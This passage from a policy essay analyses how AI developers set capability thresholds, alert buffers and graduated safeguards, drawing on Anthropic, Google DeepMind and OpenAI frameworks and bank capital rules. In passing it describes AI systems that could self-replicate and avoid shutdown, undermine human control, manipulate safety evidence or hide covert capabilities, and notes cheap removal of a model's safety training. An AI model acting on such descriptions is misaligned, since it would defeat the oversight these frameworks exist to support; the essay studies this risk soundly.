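The Bayes example shows why. A sceptical official might start with a 2% estimate that the model has crossed the threshold, while the developer starts with 20%. A flag from the saturated test would raise the official's estimate only to 2.1%, below the 5% needed to justify safeguards. A flag from the informative test would raise it to 5.8%. The developer's 20% estimate already justifies safeguards, but the developer needs the informative test to convince the official.

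Precaution can also make a developer less likely to gather that evidence. Anthropic now puts any model at least as capable as Opus 4 under the stronger safeguards and saves its expensive trials for weaker models, whose status is still in doubt. This is a sensible use of its money because another trial on a stronger model would probably not change the decision. But the result could still help governments and rivals decide whether they need safeguards too. That is a good argument for publicly funding such trials, or for requiring developers that activate safeguards as a precaution to finish the evaluation by a set date. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it promised to continue evaluating Opus 4 but gave no date.

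A company that takes precautions may still influence others by example. Anthropic says some other companies have adopted similar biological classifiers, and a company can copy a safeguard without agreeing on the size of the risk. Better evidence can also narrow disagreement, even when it is inconclusive. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after respondents saw the results of the novice trial and one another's forecasts. Respondents also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

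## Setting buffers and early warnings

Anthropic expected its biological safeguards to need several rounds of improvement, so it began work on them before any of its models required them. A developer can make starting early a rule by setting a buffer, a margin between the capability level of real concern and a lower level at which it starts to act. If the buffer is too narrow, the developer will have a dangerous model before its safeguards are ready, but an overly wide buffer makes it spend money and delay releases because of models that pose little danger.

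### What the buffer has to cover

Several things can bring a model up to the threshold before the developer is ready:

- **Progress between evaluations.** A model may pass the alert line the day after a test, and the developer won't find out until the next one.
- **Time to build safeguards.** Models keep improving while staff write filters, tighten security and test the results.
- **Measurement error.** A test can understate what a model can do.
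- **Later gains from better prompting, tools or fine-tuning.** These can make a finished model more capable months after its last test, and a thief with a copy of the weights can use them too.

The first two are lengths of time, so a developer that knows how fast models improve can convert them into capability. If capability doubles every *d* months, tests are *I* months apart and safeguards take *L* months to build, the buffer has to be at least a factor of:

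2^((*I* + *L*)/*d*)

The developer then multiplies this by a margin for measurement error and later gains.

Suppose the developer measures capability by task length, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes about half the time. It tests every 3 months, needs 6 months to build safeguards, and assumes that task length doubles every 4 months. In the worst case, the safeguards are ready 9 months after a model crosses the alert line. Task length would double 2.25 times in that period, growing by a factor of about 4.8. If the real concern begins at 40-hour tasks, the alert line should be at about 8.4 hours.

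If the doubling time is 89 days, the factor is about 8.4 and the alert line drops to 4.7 hours. Either figure needs a margin for error. If tests may understate task length by a factor of 1.3, and better tools could later raise it by half, the factor rises from 4.8 to 9.3.

| Months between tests | Months to build safeguards | Factor if task length doubles every 4 months | Factor if it doubles every 89 days |
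|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0 (already built) | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 6 | 8.0 | 17.2 |

Halving the time it takes to build safeguards shrinks the necessary buffer more than halving the time between tests, because building takes longer. A developer that has already built its safeguards needs only a small buffer.

The pace of progress is the hardest input to estimate. Both doubling times in the example are assumptions, and measured rates can differ by more than those two do. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, nine months of progress is 12 points at the trend rate that Anterola and colleagues used, but 33 points at the pace that led up to Claude Mythos Preview. The faster rate comes from a single pair of models, so it may reflect little more than when Anthropic released them.

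If the developer plans for a 4-month doubling time and the real one is 89 days, its buffer lasts 6.6 months instead of 9, and the safeguards arrive more than ten weeks late. If it plans for 89 days and the real doubling time is 4 months, it starts work about three months early. For severe harms, being late is probably much worse than being early, which is a reason to plan for the fastest pace that the evidence doesn't rule out.

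The pace can also change while the developer is preparing. If the pace doubles, the required factor squares, from 4.8 to about 23. This matters most for AI research capabilities, which can themselves speed up progress.

### Anthropic's sixfold margin

In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic designed its tests to trigger below the level of real concern, aiming for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for gains in efficiency. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

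Because the tests were a factor of 4 apart and the buffer was a factor of 6, a model that passed the alert line just after one test would still be below the level of concern at the next, but only by a factor of 1.5. Suppose the last model finished just short of the alert line, and a new 100-day run on the same computers will use ten times as much compute. The new model matches the old one's compute on day 10, is due for a test at four times that compute on day 40, and reaches the level of concern on day 60. Staff therefore have 20 days to run the tests and act on the results, while the next version of Anthropic's framework allowed about a month.

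The buffer was therefore never meant to cover the time needed to build safeguards. It was there so that training could continue while staff ran the tests. If a test triggered and the security measures weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate:

- If the test had been too cautious and the model was nowhere near the level of concern, the company would write new tests and update the policy before it resumed.
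- If the model was close, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put its security measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the level of concern, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

Turning a factor of 6 into a test score was harder. For autonomy, Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would take an expert roughly two to eight hours, such as fine-tuning an open model to insert a hidden behaviour. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and the alert went off if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic counted a single success because it thought a model with a 10% success rate could easily be improved. A model with exactly that rate would have a 65% chance of passing a task.

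These rules are cautious, but the policy contains no calculation connecting them to a factor of 6. For that, Anthropic would have needed to know how much more compute it takes to go from a model that passes half of these tasks to one that reaches the level of concern.

Version 2.0, released in October 2024, dropped the numerical buffer but kept the idea of one as an aspiration. Anthropic explained that fixed methods can go out of date and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to confidently predict the precise buffer it needed. The new version instead required Anthropic to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in techniques that a moderately resourced group could use. It took such techniques into account because someone might steal the model after the test or modify it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products.

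Staff also had to make an informal forecast of how much the results would rise with further training and better elicitation before the next full round of tests. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the safeguards were ready.

The new version kept the fourfold trigger but extended the three-month interval to six months, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. In the table, this raises the factor from 4.8 to 8. To offset the increase, better tests would have to cut the margin for error by about 40%. That is possible, since Anthropic's early tests were crude, but the company published no estimate of the improvement.

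Anthropic's schedule compared each new model with the last one that had gone through a full assessment, rather than the last one released, which is worth copying because small gains add up. If each release is 1.3 times as capable as the one before, no single step comes near a factor of 4, but the sixth release since the last assessment exceeds it. Google DeepMind also measures change from the last fully assessed version.

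Without a fixed number, the size of the buffer depended on how uncertain Anthropic was about the risk. In version 2.0, Anthropic predicted that there might be a long period when it would apply the safeguards because it couldn't rule out the risk, even though models were not demonstrably close to a threshold. It did this for Claude Opus 4 seven months later. This kind of buffer adjusts to the quality of the evidence, but outsiders can't check its size in advance.

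### From trigger to checkpoint

The first policy also set a threshold at early signs of autonomous replication, which is a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown without human help. A model that passed half the autonomy tasks would have needed the full ASL-3 safeguards, even though Anthropic thought such a model was unlikely to survive in the real world or get past simple security.

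Version 2.0 replaced this trigger with a checkpoint, a capability level that calls for more evaluation and preparation but doesn't automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it had chosen the original threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought these capabilities required ASL-3.

A model reached the checkpoint if it could independently complete a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks. A model that couldn't do this was safely below the threshold for AI research, so Anthropic could skip the harder tests. Once a model reached the checkpoint, the company would test for the full threshold, specify the safeguards for it in more detail, and review its list of dangerous capabilities. It also aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by then.

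A checkpoint gives a developer much less reason to avoid a high score, because reaching it requires some extra testing and planning rather than a pause. But Anthropic put off designing the safeguards until a model reached the checkpoint, which left only the time between checkpoint and threshold to design and build them. The company already expected that dramatic acceleration of AI research would require security against state attackers. A checkpoint is more useful if the developer has decided which safeguards to build by the time a model reaches it.

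Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, has a single threshold for AI research and no checkpoint below it. It says it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. It requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed. The public therefore learns of these risks sooner, but only after the company has the model.

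### Alert thresholds at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level, and the gap between the two is the buffer. The company can base the alert threshold on expert judgement and other information as well as test results. It can also run lighter tests on versions released between full assessments to confirm that they remain below the critical level.

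Google told the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, that an alert means a model may reach the critical level before the next evaluations. This definition doesn't mention the time needed to build safeguards. In the example, an alert line that covers only the three months between tests is a factor of 1.7 below the threshold, while one that also allows six months to build safeguards is a factor of 4.8 below. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that Google applies some safeguards before models reach critical levels, so it may not need the wider buffer. But a developer that copied the definition without those early safeguards would get its warning too late.

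Several Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, have reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro says the company looks at how far a model, as part of a larger system, could lower the cost of high-impact attacks. After Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold, the company gave its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, additional cyber tests, according to ConductAtlas, a site that analyses AI companies' documents. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), as quoted by ConductAtlas, reports that the newer model was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro and also reached the alert threshold, but not the critical level. Google DeepMind continued to deploy cyber mitigations.

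The alert worked as an early warning should, leading to closer testing and continued safeguards without anyone declaring either model dangerous. But Gemini 3.1 Pro got the same result as Gemini 3 Pro despite being more capable. Once a model has passed an alert line, the line can't show how much of the buffer later models have used. A developer could add a second alert line closer to the threshold, or publish an estimate of the remaining distance.

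Two months after that model card, the company added its Tracked Capability Levels, which Flynn and colleagues describe as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. A model that reaches a tracked level may already pose a significant risk, whereas an alert threshold is a warning about a later model. The tracked level for misalignment covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that the company can't rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. The company then carries out periodic risk assessments that include high-risk internal uses. Cyber has no tracked level, so the alert threshold is the only formal warning there.

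Google DeepMind may also adjust its alert thresholds, or test more often, if progress speeds up and the buffer is no longer adequate. If a model sets off an alert but is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, the response plan may include updating the alert threshold. This is sensible when a test was too easy, but it also lets the company get rid of an inconvenient alert. Anthropic's first policy allowed the same kind of correction but required a published change to the policy, with board approval, before training resumed. That is a stronger protection because outsiders can see that the threshold has changed.

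### Two thresholds in sequence

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two thresholds that frameworks typically use in sequence. A model crosses an "enabling capability threshold" when it has an ability that could lead to extreme harm without further safeguards. Meta's example is PhD-level proficiency in biology. The developer then applies an "acceptable training or deployment threshold" to decide whether the model, with its safeguards, is safe enough to train further or release.

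The Forum argues that this sequence avoids building safeguards too early or too late. That is true only if preparation begins before the capability threshold. In the example, a developer that starts preparing at that threshold has to hold its model back for six months before it can pass the deployment threshold. The sequence therefore needs an alert line before the capability threshold.

OpenAI prepared in this way for biology. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in June 2025, as OpenAI's models approached the High threshold, the company described how it was strengthening safeguards, expanding tests, working with outside experts and adding security controls. In July it treated ChatGPT agent as High and launched it with those protections. OpenAI had described the work publicly less than two months before launching the first model that needed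 it, so it had presumably begun much of it earlier.

The size of a buffer also changes when the threshold moves. Some companies measure the risk a model adds beyond what rival models already make possible. When a rival releases a stronger model, the added risk falls, and the buffer seems to grow even though the developer has built nothing. Anthropic's first policy avoided this by leaving other companies' language models out of the baseline. It did allow a model to move to a lower safety level if society's defences improved, which is a better reason for a buffer to grow.

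### Warning signs for AI research

For AI research, the main measure to watch is the pace of progress. Davidson's rough research note *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) sets the danger threshold at AI that could triple the pace of software progress compared with 2020–23. Software progress means getting the same capability from less computation. If a company used to halve the training compute it needed for a given capability each year, tripling the pace would cut it to an eighth each year. Davidson thinks this would probably require AI that can automate more than 75% of AI research tasks.

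He proposes two warning signs. The first is that a company makes three years' worth of software progress in 18 months and AI is plausibly the cause. Companies would measure this every two months. If AI is very likely the cause, they could instead look for one year's worth of progress in six months.

The second sign is meant to catch a jump so sudden that little time passes between double and triple speed. The company gives the model ten AI research tasks, chosen so that a model unable to do five of them on its own almost certainly couldn't triple the pace of research. If the model passes, the company pauses. If the company doubts that the model speeds up research, it gives a few employees access and measures their productivity in a randomised trial. If it then decides to go ahead, it reviews that decision every month for six months.

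The first sign can arrive late even without a sudden jump. If the pace of progress doubles every year, it will be 3.2 times normal by the time the company has made three years of progress in 18 months, and the warning will come about five weeks after the danger line. The six-month version gives a warning when the pace is 2.4 times normal, about four months before the line. The longer period filters out lucky streaks but uses up the whole buffer, so the task-based test is needed in gradual cases too.

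Anthropic's threshold for AI research, a doubling of overall progress, may be closer to Davidson's danger line than to his warning sign. In Anthropic's illustration, compute and software each contribute a factor of 3 in a normal year, for a total of 9, and a year at double the pace reaches 81. If compute still grows by a factor of 3, software has to contribute a factor of 27, which is three times its normal pace.

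Davidson's warning sign would come when software contributes a factor of 9, which brings the total to 27, or 1.5 times the normal overall pace. METR's calculation of 1.97 for Anthropic's models in mid-2026 would be well past that point if AI-driven software progress caused the acceleration. The comparison is rough because the two proposals use different baselines and Anthropic's factors are only illustrative, but it suggests that a developer using Anthropic's threshold should want a warning well before the pace doubles.

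### Where buffers fail

Davidson proposes that a company pause at either warning sign unless it already has protections such as security against state attackers and outside approval of major decisions. Anthropic's first policy also called for a pause at the warning line if safeguards weren't ready. Both impose the full requirement at the warning stage, so the cliff effect is just as large but occurs at a lower capability level.

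In the earlier example, a point of capability was worth $10 million a year and the safeguards cost $60 million, so the dominated range was 6 points wide. If the alert line requires all the safeguards, that range starts at the alert line instead of the threshold. If it requires only $6 million of testing and preparation, the dominated range at the alert line is 0.6 points. Most of the cost increase still comes at the threshold, but the developer has had time to reduce it. An alert should therefore usually require preparation and any safeguards cheap enough to add at once, and leave the rest for later.

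A wide buffer also catches many harmless models. If a developer sets the alert line for an 89-day doubling time but the real doubling time is 4 months, a year's worth of releases would fall inside the buffer. If each release needed full safeguards, the developer would spend about $60 million before any model reached the level of concern, and users would face a year of wrongly blocked requests. Developers under that pressure are likely to move the line or stop taking it seriously.

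Buffers work especially badly for safeguards that take years to build. In its first policy, Anthropic guessed that security for ASL-4 would need several years of planning. With a two-year lead time, tests every three months and a doubling time of four months, the alert line would have to be about 108 times lower than the threshold. For a threshold at 40-hour tasks, that is 22 minutes. An alert that early is little help in predicting when the threshold will be reached. It makes more sense to start such projects on a fixed date, regardless of test results.

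Developers train models in discrete sizes, so a large enough jump from one model to the next can skip the buffer. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that, based on evaluations from the previous few days, it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyber. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It paused the internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security controls, so at least some preparation was unfinished when the warning came.

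Forecasts made before training can help with jumps, and Anthropic's first policy required them, though only to inform its leaders. More frequent tests during training can also help, and the same policy suggested that higher safety levels might need one at every doubling of effective compute. In the 100-day run, testing that often would move the first warning from day 40 to day 20, leaving 40 days before the level of concern instead of 20. But a half-trained model hasn't had all its fine-tuning, and its performance may not rise steadily with compute, so it can fail on day 20 at tasks that the finished model will complete easily.

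## Grading the response instead of switching it on

A buffer gives a developer time to prepare, but most of the burden still comes at once when a model reaches the threshold. A graduated response makes that jump smaller. Safeguards can increase in steps or continuously, apply only to the dangerous ability, or differ between users. A framework can also require the developer to argue that the risk is low, instead of listing safeguards. Each of these designs lacks some advantage of a single sharp step.

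### More and smaller steps

In the earlier example, safeguards cost a developer $60 million a year and each point of capability was worth $10 million. With a single step at threshold *T*, the dominated range is 6 points wide. Suppose a designer splits the step into three of $20 million each, at *T*, *T* + 4 and *T* + 8. The developer earns back the cost of each step after 2 points, so there are now three dominated ranges of 2 points each. They still total 6 points because the total cost hasn't changed.

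But the developer has less to gain from a false report. Declaring a model just below a step when it is just above saves $20 million a year, instead of $60 million with a single step. Over five months the saving is $8 million, so if outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering the false report, a penalty above $80 million is enough to deter it, compared with $240 million for a single step.

To avoid the full $60 million, the developer would have to report that a model at least 8 points above *T* is below it. With the standard error of 3 points used earlier, a single test produces an error that large at most 0.4% of the time. A model 2 points above *T* scores below it about a quarter of the time.

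The spacing between steps also matters, because if they are less than 2 points apart, the developer reaches the next step before it has earned back the cost of the last, and the three ranges merge into one of 6 points. Steps close together also require more precise tests. A model halfway between two of the three steps is only 2 points from each, so a single test puts it in the wrong band about half the time. To get the band right 90% of the time, the test would need a standard error of about 1.2 points.

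Splitting the step can also delay protection. If the first step is at *T*, the full safeguards aren't due until *T* + 8, which is more than six months later at 15 points a year. The designer can avoid the delay by placing the steps at *T* − 8, *T* − 4 and *T*, so that the full safeguards are in place at the original threshold. The developer then spends about $16 million more on early safeguards, some for models that may not need them.

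Google DeepMind's tracked levels are an example of an added step. Anthropic's policy would allow one in AI research, where the planned response already consists of separate measures. For example, a company could start comprehensive logging of AI development when progress reaches 1.5 times its normal pace and leave the more expensive measures for later.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes industry-wide thresholds that would also divide the response into steps. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before each successive threshold. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow. This would replace one decision about superintelligence with a series of smaller ones, but the size of the steps would depend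 on thresholds the industry hasn't yet agreed on.

OpenAI's own framework went in the opposite direction, from four levels to two. The first version, from 2023, rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category of risk. In April 2025 OpenAI kept only High and Critical, which it described as "two clear thresholds that map to specific operational commitments". High means a model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical means it could introduce unprecedented ones.

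This change removed less than it seems to, because the first version let OpenAI deploy a model rated Medium just as it could one rated Low. The two lower ratings did give outsiders a simple sign that a model was partway to High. OpenAI still publishes its test findings with each frontier release, but readers now have to judge for themselves how close the model is to High.

### Replacing the steps with a ramp

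On a ramp, the cost of safeguards rises steadily from zero at *T* to $60 million at the top. If the ramp is 12 points wide, each extra point of capability adds $5 million in safeguards and $10 million in value, so the developer always gains from a better model. Any ramp wider than 6 points removes the dominated range. A narrower ramp leaves the whole 6-point range in place but reduces the losses within it. With a 5-point ramp, for instance, the developer is at most $10 million a year worse off.

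| | One $60 million step | Three $20 million steps | 12-point ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total dominated range | 6 points | 6 points | None |
| Yearly gain or loss from a model 2 points above *T* | $40 million loss | Breaks even | $10 million gain |
| Most a developer can save each year by understating capability by 2 points | $60 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| Distance from *T* to full safeguards | 0 points | 8 points | 12 points |

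The developer still keeps only half the value of each point it adds on the ramp, so it has less reason to improve its models there. It also has a reason to dispute every test result, since each point adds $5 million to the cost of safeguards. With a single step, it would only have reason to dispute results near the threshold.

A gradual response needs safeguards that a developer can add in small amounts. Monitoring is a good candidate because its cost grows with use. A developer could check a rising share of a model's activity, or check the same share with increasingly capable monitors. Anthropic's 2024 plan for biological safeguards took a similar approach to individual requests. Small, cheap models would scan the content, and a more capable model would check it only if they found something suspicious. If the detailed check cost 100 times as much as the quick one and 1% of requests needed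 it, the average cost per request would be twice that of the quick check alone. Running the detailed check on every request would cost about 50 times more than that.

A developer can also grade a pause by slowing down instead of stopping. In the earlier example, a two-year pause while rivals advanced by 15 points a year left a developer 30 points behind. Two years at half speed would leave it 15 points behind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but wants legislation to include speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. A speed limit is easier to accept than a ban on further training, but regulators would have to measure the speed, which has proved difficult under Anthropic's threshold for AI research.

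### How bank regulators grade a response

The capital conservation buffer in bank regulation is a graduated rule with published numbers. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, introduced it in 2010 as part of Basel III. A bank must have common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, equal to at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets. The buffer adds 2.5 percentage points, for a total of 7%.

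A bank that falls below 7% can keep operating, but it has to retain part of its earnings. The rest is the most it can pay out in dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses:

| Common equity ratio | Share of earnings the bank must keep | Most it can pay out of $1 billion in earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Above 7% | 0% | No limit from the buffer |
| 6.375% to 7% | 40% | $600 million |
| 5.75% to 6.375% | 60% | $400 million |
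| 5.125% to 5.75% | 80% | $200 million |
| 4.5% to 5.125% | 100% | Nothing |

The restriction also helps fix the problem. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in risk-weighted assets, a capital ratio of 6.9% and $1 billion in earnings. It has to keep at least $400 million of those earnings, which raises the ratio to 7.3% if its assets don't change. An AI framework could copy this by requiring a developer to devote a growing share of its computing power to developing the safeguards it lacks as its models approach a threshold. The requirement would slow the developer down and make it better prepared.

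The Basel rule tightens in steps as a bank's capital ratio falls, and the first step is the largest. A bank with a ratio of 7.01% can pay out all its earnings, while one at 6.99% has to keep 40%. During the Covid-19 pandemic, regulators encouraged banks to use their buffers but worried that banks would cut lending to avoid it. Investors may also treat any restriction on dividends as a sign of trouble, so even a small first step could have a large effect.

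The rule also depends on a measurement that AI developers don't have. Banks calculate their capital ratios under detailed common rules, and supervisors can inspect the accounts. The two sides can argue about the risk weights, but they are using a known formula. No AI test is reliable enough to justify a threshold as precise as 6.375%.

### Separate thresholds for separate dangers

A designer can also divide the response by type of danger. Suppose the $60 million pays for biological filters, cyber monitoring and controls on AI research at $20 million each. If a framework gives each model one overall level, a model that becomes dangerous only in biology triggers all $60 million of spending. With a separate threshold for each domain, it triggers only the $20 million for biological filters, which cuts the jump in spending to a third without requiring finer measurements in any domain.

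In version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024, Anthropic redefined AI Safety Levels to refer only to groups of safeguards. The levels had previously described models too, so a model could itself be "ASL-3". The change let Anthropic match safeguards to specific capabilities instead of broad categories of model. When it activated the ASL-3 deployment safeguards for Claude Opus 4, it could therefore start with classifiers for biological weapons alone.

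Version 2.1 separated two levels of AI research capability and added a threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Because thresholds don't fall into natural groups, Anthropic promised to reconsider the whole list whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards.

Separate thresholds reduce the jump only if models cross them at different times. OpenAI treated a model as High in biology in July 2025 and in cybersecurity about seven months later, so it could spread the work. A large new model might cross several thresholds at once and bring back the full $60 million jump. Some safeguards also serve every domain, so a developer that has secured a model's weights because of biological risk has already paid for much of the security that the cyber threshold requires.

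The division can also understate risk, because a model that combines moderate hacking skill with a strong ability to work alone may be more dangerous than either score suggests. OpenAI's proposal for industry-wide thresholds avoids this by using perplexity, which, People Matters reports, the company considers its closest approximation of a model's IQ. But a measure of overall ability can't show which safeguards a model needs, so the proposal adds other evaluations.

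### Different safeguards for different users

A model is riskier when anyone can use it than when only a few vetted laboratories can, so version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy allowed different safeguards for different settings. A model open to the general public had to withstand intensive red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat its safeguards. For internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted customers, the policy instead required access controls and monitoring.

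Anthropic planned to compensate for the safeguards it relaxed by vetting partners on their overall trustworthiness and on how beneficial their use of the model would be. OpenAI's Daybreak programme similarly gives approved users access to cyber capabilities that it withholds from others.

Exempting vetted users can also shrink the step. Suppose half of the $60 million is revenue lost because filters block harmless requests. If vetting recovers $20 million of that and costs $5 million to run, the net cost of the threshold falls to $45 million and the dominated range to 4.5 points. But nobody has good data on how much risk vetting removes, and Anterola and colleagues assumed the factor they used for vetted access.

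Anthropic has also released the same underlying model as two products, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, with different safeguards. Both are on the same side of any capability threshold because they have the same underlying ability. This lets Anthropic match the safeguards to the setting without training a weaker model. But a thief who stole the weights could remove the safeguards from either version, so the security around both has to match what the model can do without safeguards.

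Access can vary by stage of development as well as by customer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate protections for research, internal use and external release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During training, when the company is less sure of a model's behaviour, it relies mostly on monitoring and sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach. It trains frontier models without live internet access. As access widens, it relies more on the model's alignment and on controls built into the surrounding system. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases.

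Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would extend tiered access to the whole industry:

- **AI for Learning** has deliberately limited capabilities. Anyone can use it anonymously or download the weights.
- **AI for Exploration** serves researchers, developers and businesses. Registration, identity checks and monitoring become stricter as capability rises.
- **Full-Scale Frontier AI** is open only to vetted organisations for approved purposes, with full logging and no public download.

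A system's tier depends on its capability, its autonomy, the dangers of the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. The highest tier it reaches on any of these four measures applies to the whole system, so a developer can't move a powerful model into the lowest tier by calling it educational. A system without adequate evidence of safety may go up a tier until the developer provides that evidence.

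The rule creates a new cliff, because a small change on one measure can move a system to a higher tier even if the other three stay the same. Toh and Jain describe a smoother alternative, a maximum breadth of access between 0 and 1 that falls as capability, autonomy or potential harm rises. But they give no formula or values for it, and their curves are only illustrations, so a regulator would still have to decide how much access to remove for each increase in capability.

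Toh and Jain want independent bodies to define and oversee the tiers. They admit that the plan depends on a young science of evaluation and would concentrate frontier capability in fewer hands. The plan also moves part of the cliff effect from models to people, because two researchers with the same skills could get very different access if one works for a university that passes the vetting and the other works alone.

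None of this works once the public can download the weights, because the developer can no longer monitor use, revoke access or repair a safeguard. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing power. Publishing weights is therefore a sharp step in itself, and a developer should base the decision on what the model could do without its safeguards.

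### Requiring an argument instead of a list

A framework can also require a certain level of safety and leave the developer to show how it has reached it. Anthropic found that fixed lists of controls for future models were "overly rigid". Version 3.4 of its policy recommends that developers instead make a "strong argument" that their systems won't make particular catastrophes significantly more likely. The argument has to cover more capable attackers as models improve:

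| Capability | Whom or what the argument must address |
|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams |
| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Well-resourced teams |
| Automated research in key fields | Teams backed by leading states, malicious insiders and the AI systems themselves |

Anthropic's policy comes closest to a gradual response for misalignment, where the amount of evidence required also rises. While sabotage by a model is merely plausible, Anthropic would accept a fairly simple argument based on what the model can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer would also need evidence about the model's behaviour and about internal restrictions, code review and monitoring. If AI systems do much of the safety research themselves, the argument has to allow for the possibility that they have manipulated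 the evidence.

In practice, the argument is a set of connected claims. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report makes eight claims about misalignment, some with several supporting claims, in more than 60 pages including appendices. For example, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely to be pervasive. It adds that if such misalignment exists, safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

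Small differences in judgement can have a large effect on the conclusion. Suppose one reviewer puts the chance of hidden misalignment at 2% and the chance that safeguards fail to contain it at 40%, so the risk of catastrophe by this route is 0.8%. Another reviewer might read the same evidence and choose 10% and 50%, which gives 5%. Either reviewer could check a list of required controls in much less time, but they wouldn't learn from it how much risk remains.

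A separate argument about risk can support a decision even when the threshold is in dispute, as it was for Anthropic's July 2026 models. Under a rule based only on the threshold, Anthropic would have had to settle that dispute to know whether it needed stronger safeguards. With the separate argument, METR and Anthropic could still agree that the risk was low.

Before Anthropic rewrote its policy, it began to separate the argument about risk from the capability threshold. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Deciding whether a new model is clearly better than an old one is far easier than deciding whether it can replace a junior researcher. Reaching this trigger required a report rather than a pause, so Anthropic had less reason to avoid it.

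The main weakness is that somebody has to decide whether an argument is strong enough. Anthropic accepts that developers may have very different standards and thinks third parties should ultimately judge the arguments. For now, its executives judge the company's own. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. This extra check is sensible because a company could use such an argument to excuse almost anything.

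Amodei's proposed legislation would give outsiders more of this power. According to Mathur, companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would also test the models. A developer would find it harder to approve its own weak argument, but regulators would need enough expertise to reject a weak argument that is long and technical.

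### When a sharp step is better

Many safeguards have a large fixed cost. For example, a developer has to build a classifier before screening any requests, and the work is similar whether the model is slightly or extremely dangerous. Suppose $45 million of the $60 million is fixed and only $15 million can rise gradually over 12 points. The dominated range is then still about 5.1 points, compared with 6 under a single step, so the ramp adds a lot of complexity for little benefit.

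Some safeguards also provide little protection until they cover every route an attacker could use. If a company secures half of the servers that store a model's weights, a thief can attack the other half. If it filters biological questions in one product but not another, a determined user will switch products. It therefore makes sense to require these safeguards in full, all at once.

A step is also easier to verify. An outsider can check whether a classifier is running or whether two people must authorise access to the weights. Under a ramp, the outsider has to check how capable the model is, how strong the safeguards must be at that score, and whether the developer's safeguards are that strong. If the score has a standard error of 3 points, the 12-point ramp would typically set spending about $12 million too high or too low for a model near the middle of the ramp. A single step produces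 larger errors, but they are rare for models far from the threshold.

Clear requirements also motivate people inside a company, as they did when Anthropic developed its biological classifiers. Crossing a threshold can also be a signal to governments and rivals. Uncertain test results weakened that signal in Anthropic's case, but requirements that increase gradually might not produce one at all.

A graduated rule can also weaken without anyone noticing. If a company cuts a requirement by 10% in each of five revisions, the total cut is 41%, though no single change looks dramatic. Revisions can come quickly. Anthropic revised version 3.0 of its policy four times in less than five months. A company can still break a promise under a sharp rule, but the break is easier to see. When Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause, critics could identify exactly what had changed.

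Slippage is also harder to track when requirements are spread across several documents. In the list that thezvi discusses, Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic's main policy now sits alongside a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding rules for internal deployment. A company that grades its response should publish the whole schedule in one place and show how each revision changes the requirements for the same model.

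### Choosing between a step and a ramp

A designer can choose separately for each safeguard by asking these questions in order:

1. **Does half of the safeguard provide roughly half of the protection?** If not, use a step.
2. **Does danger rise gradually with capability?** If it jumps at a recognisable point, put a step just before that point.
3. **Is most of the cost variable?** If most of it is fixed, a ramp will do little to improve incentives.
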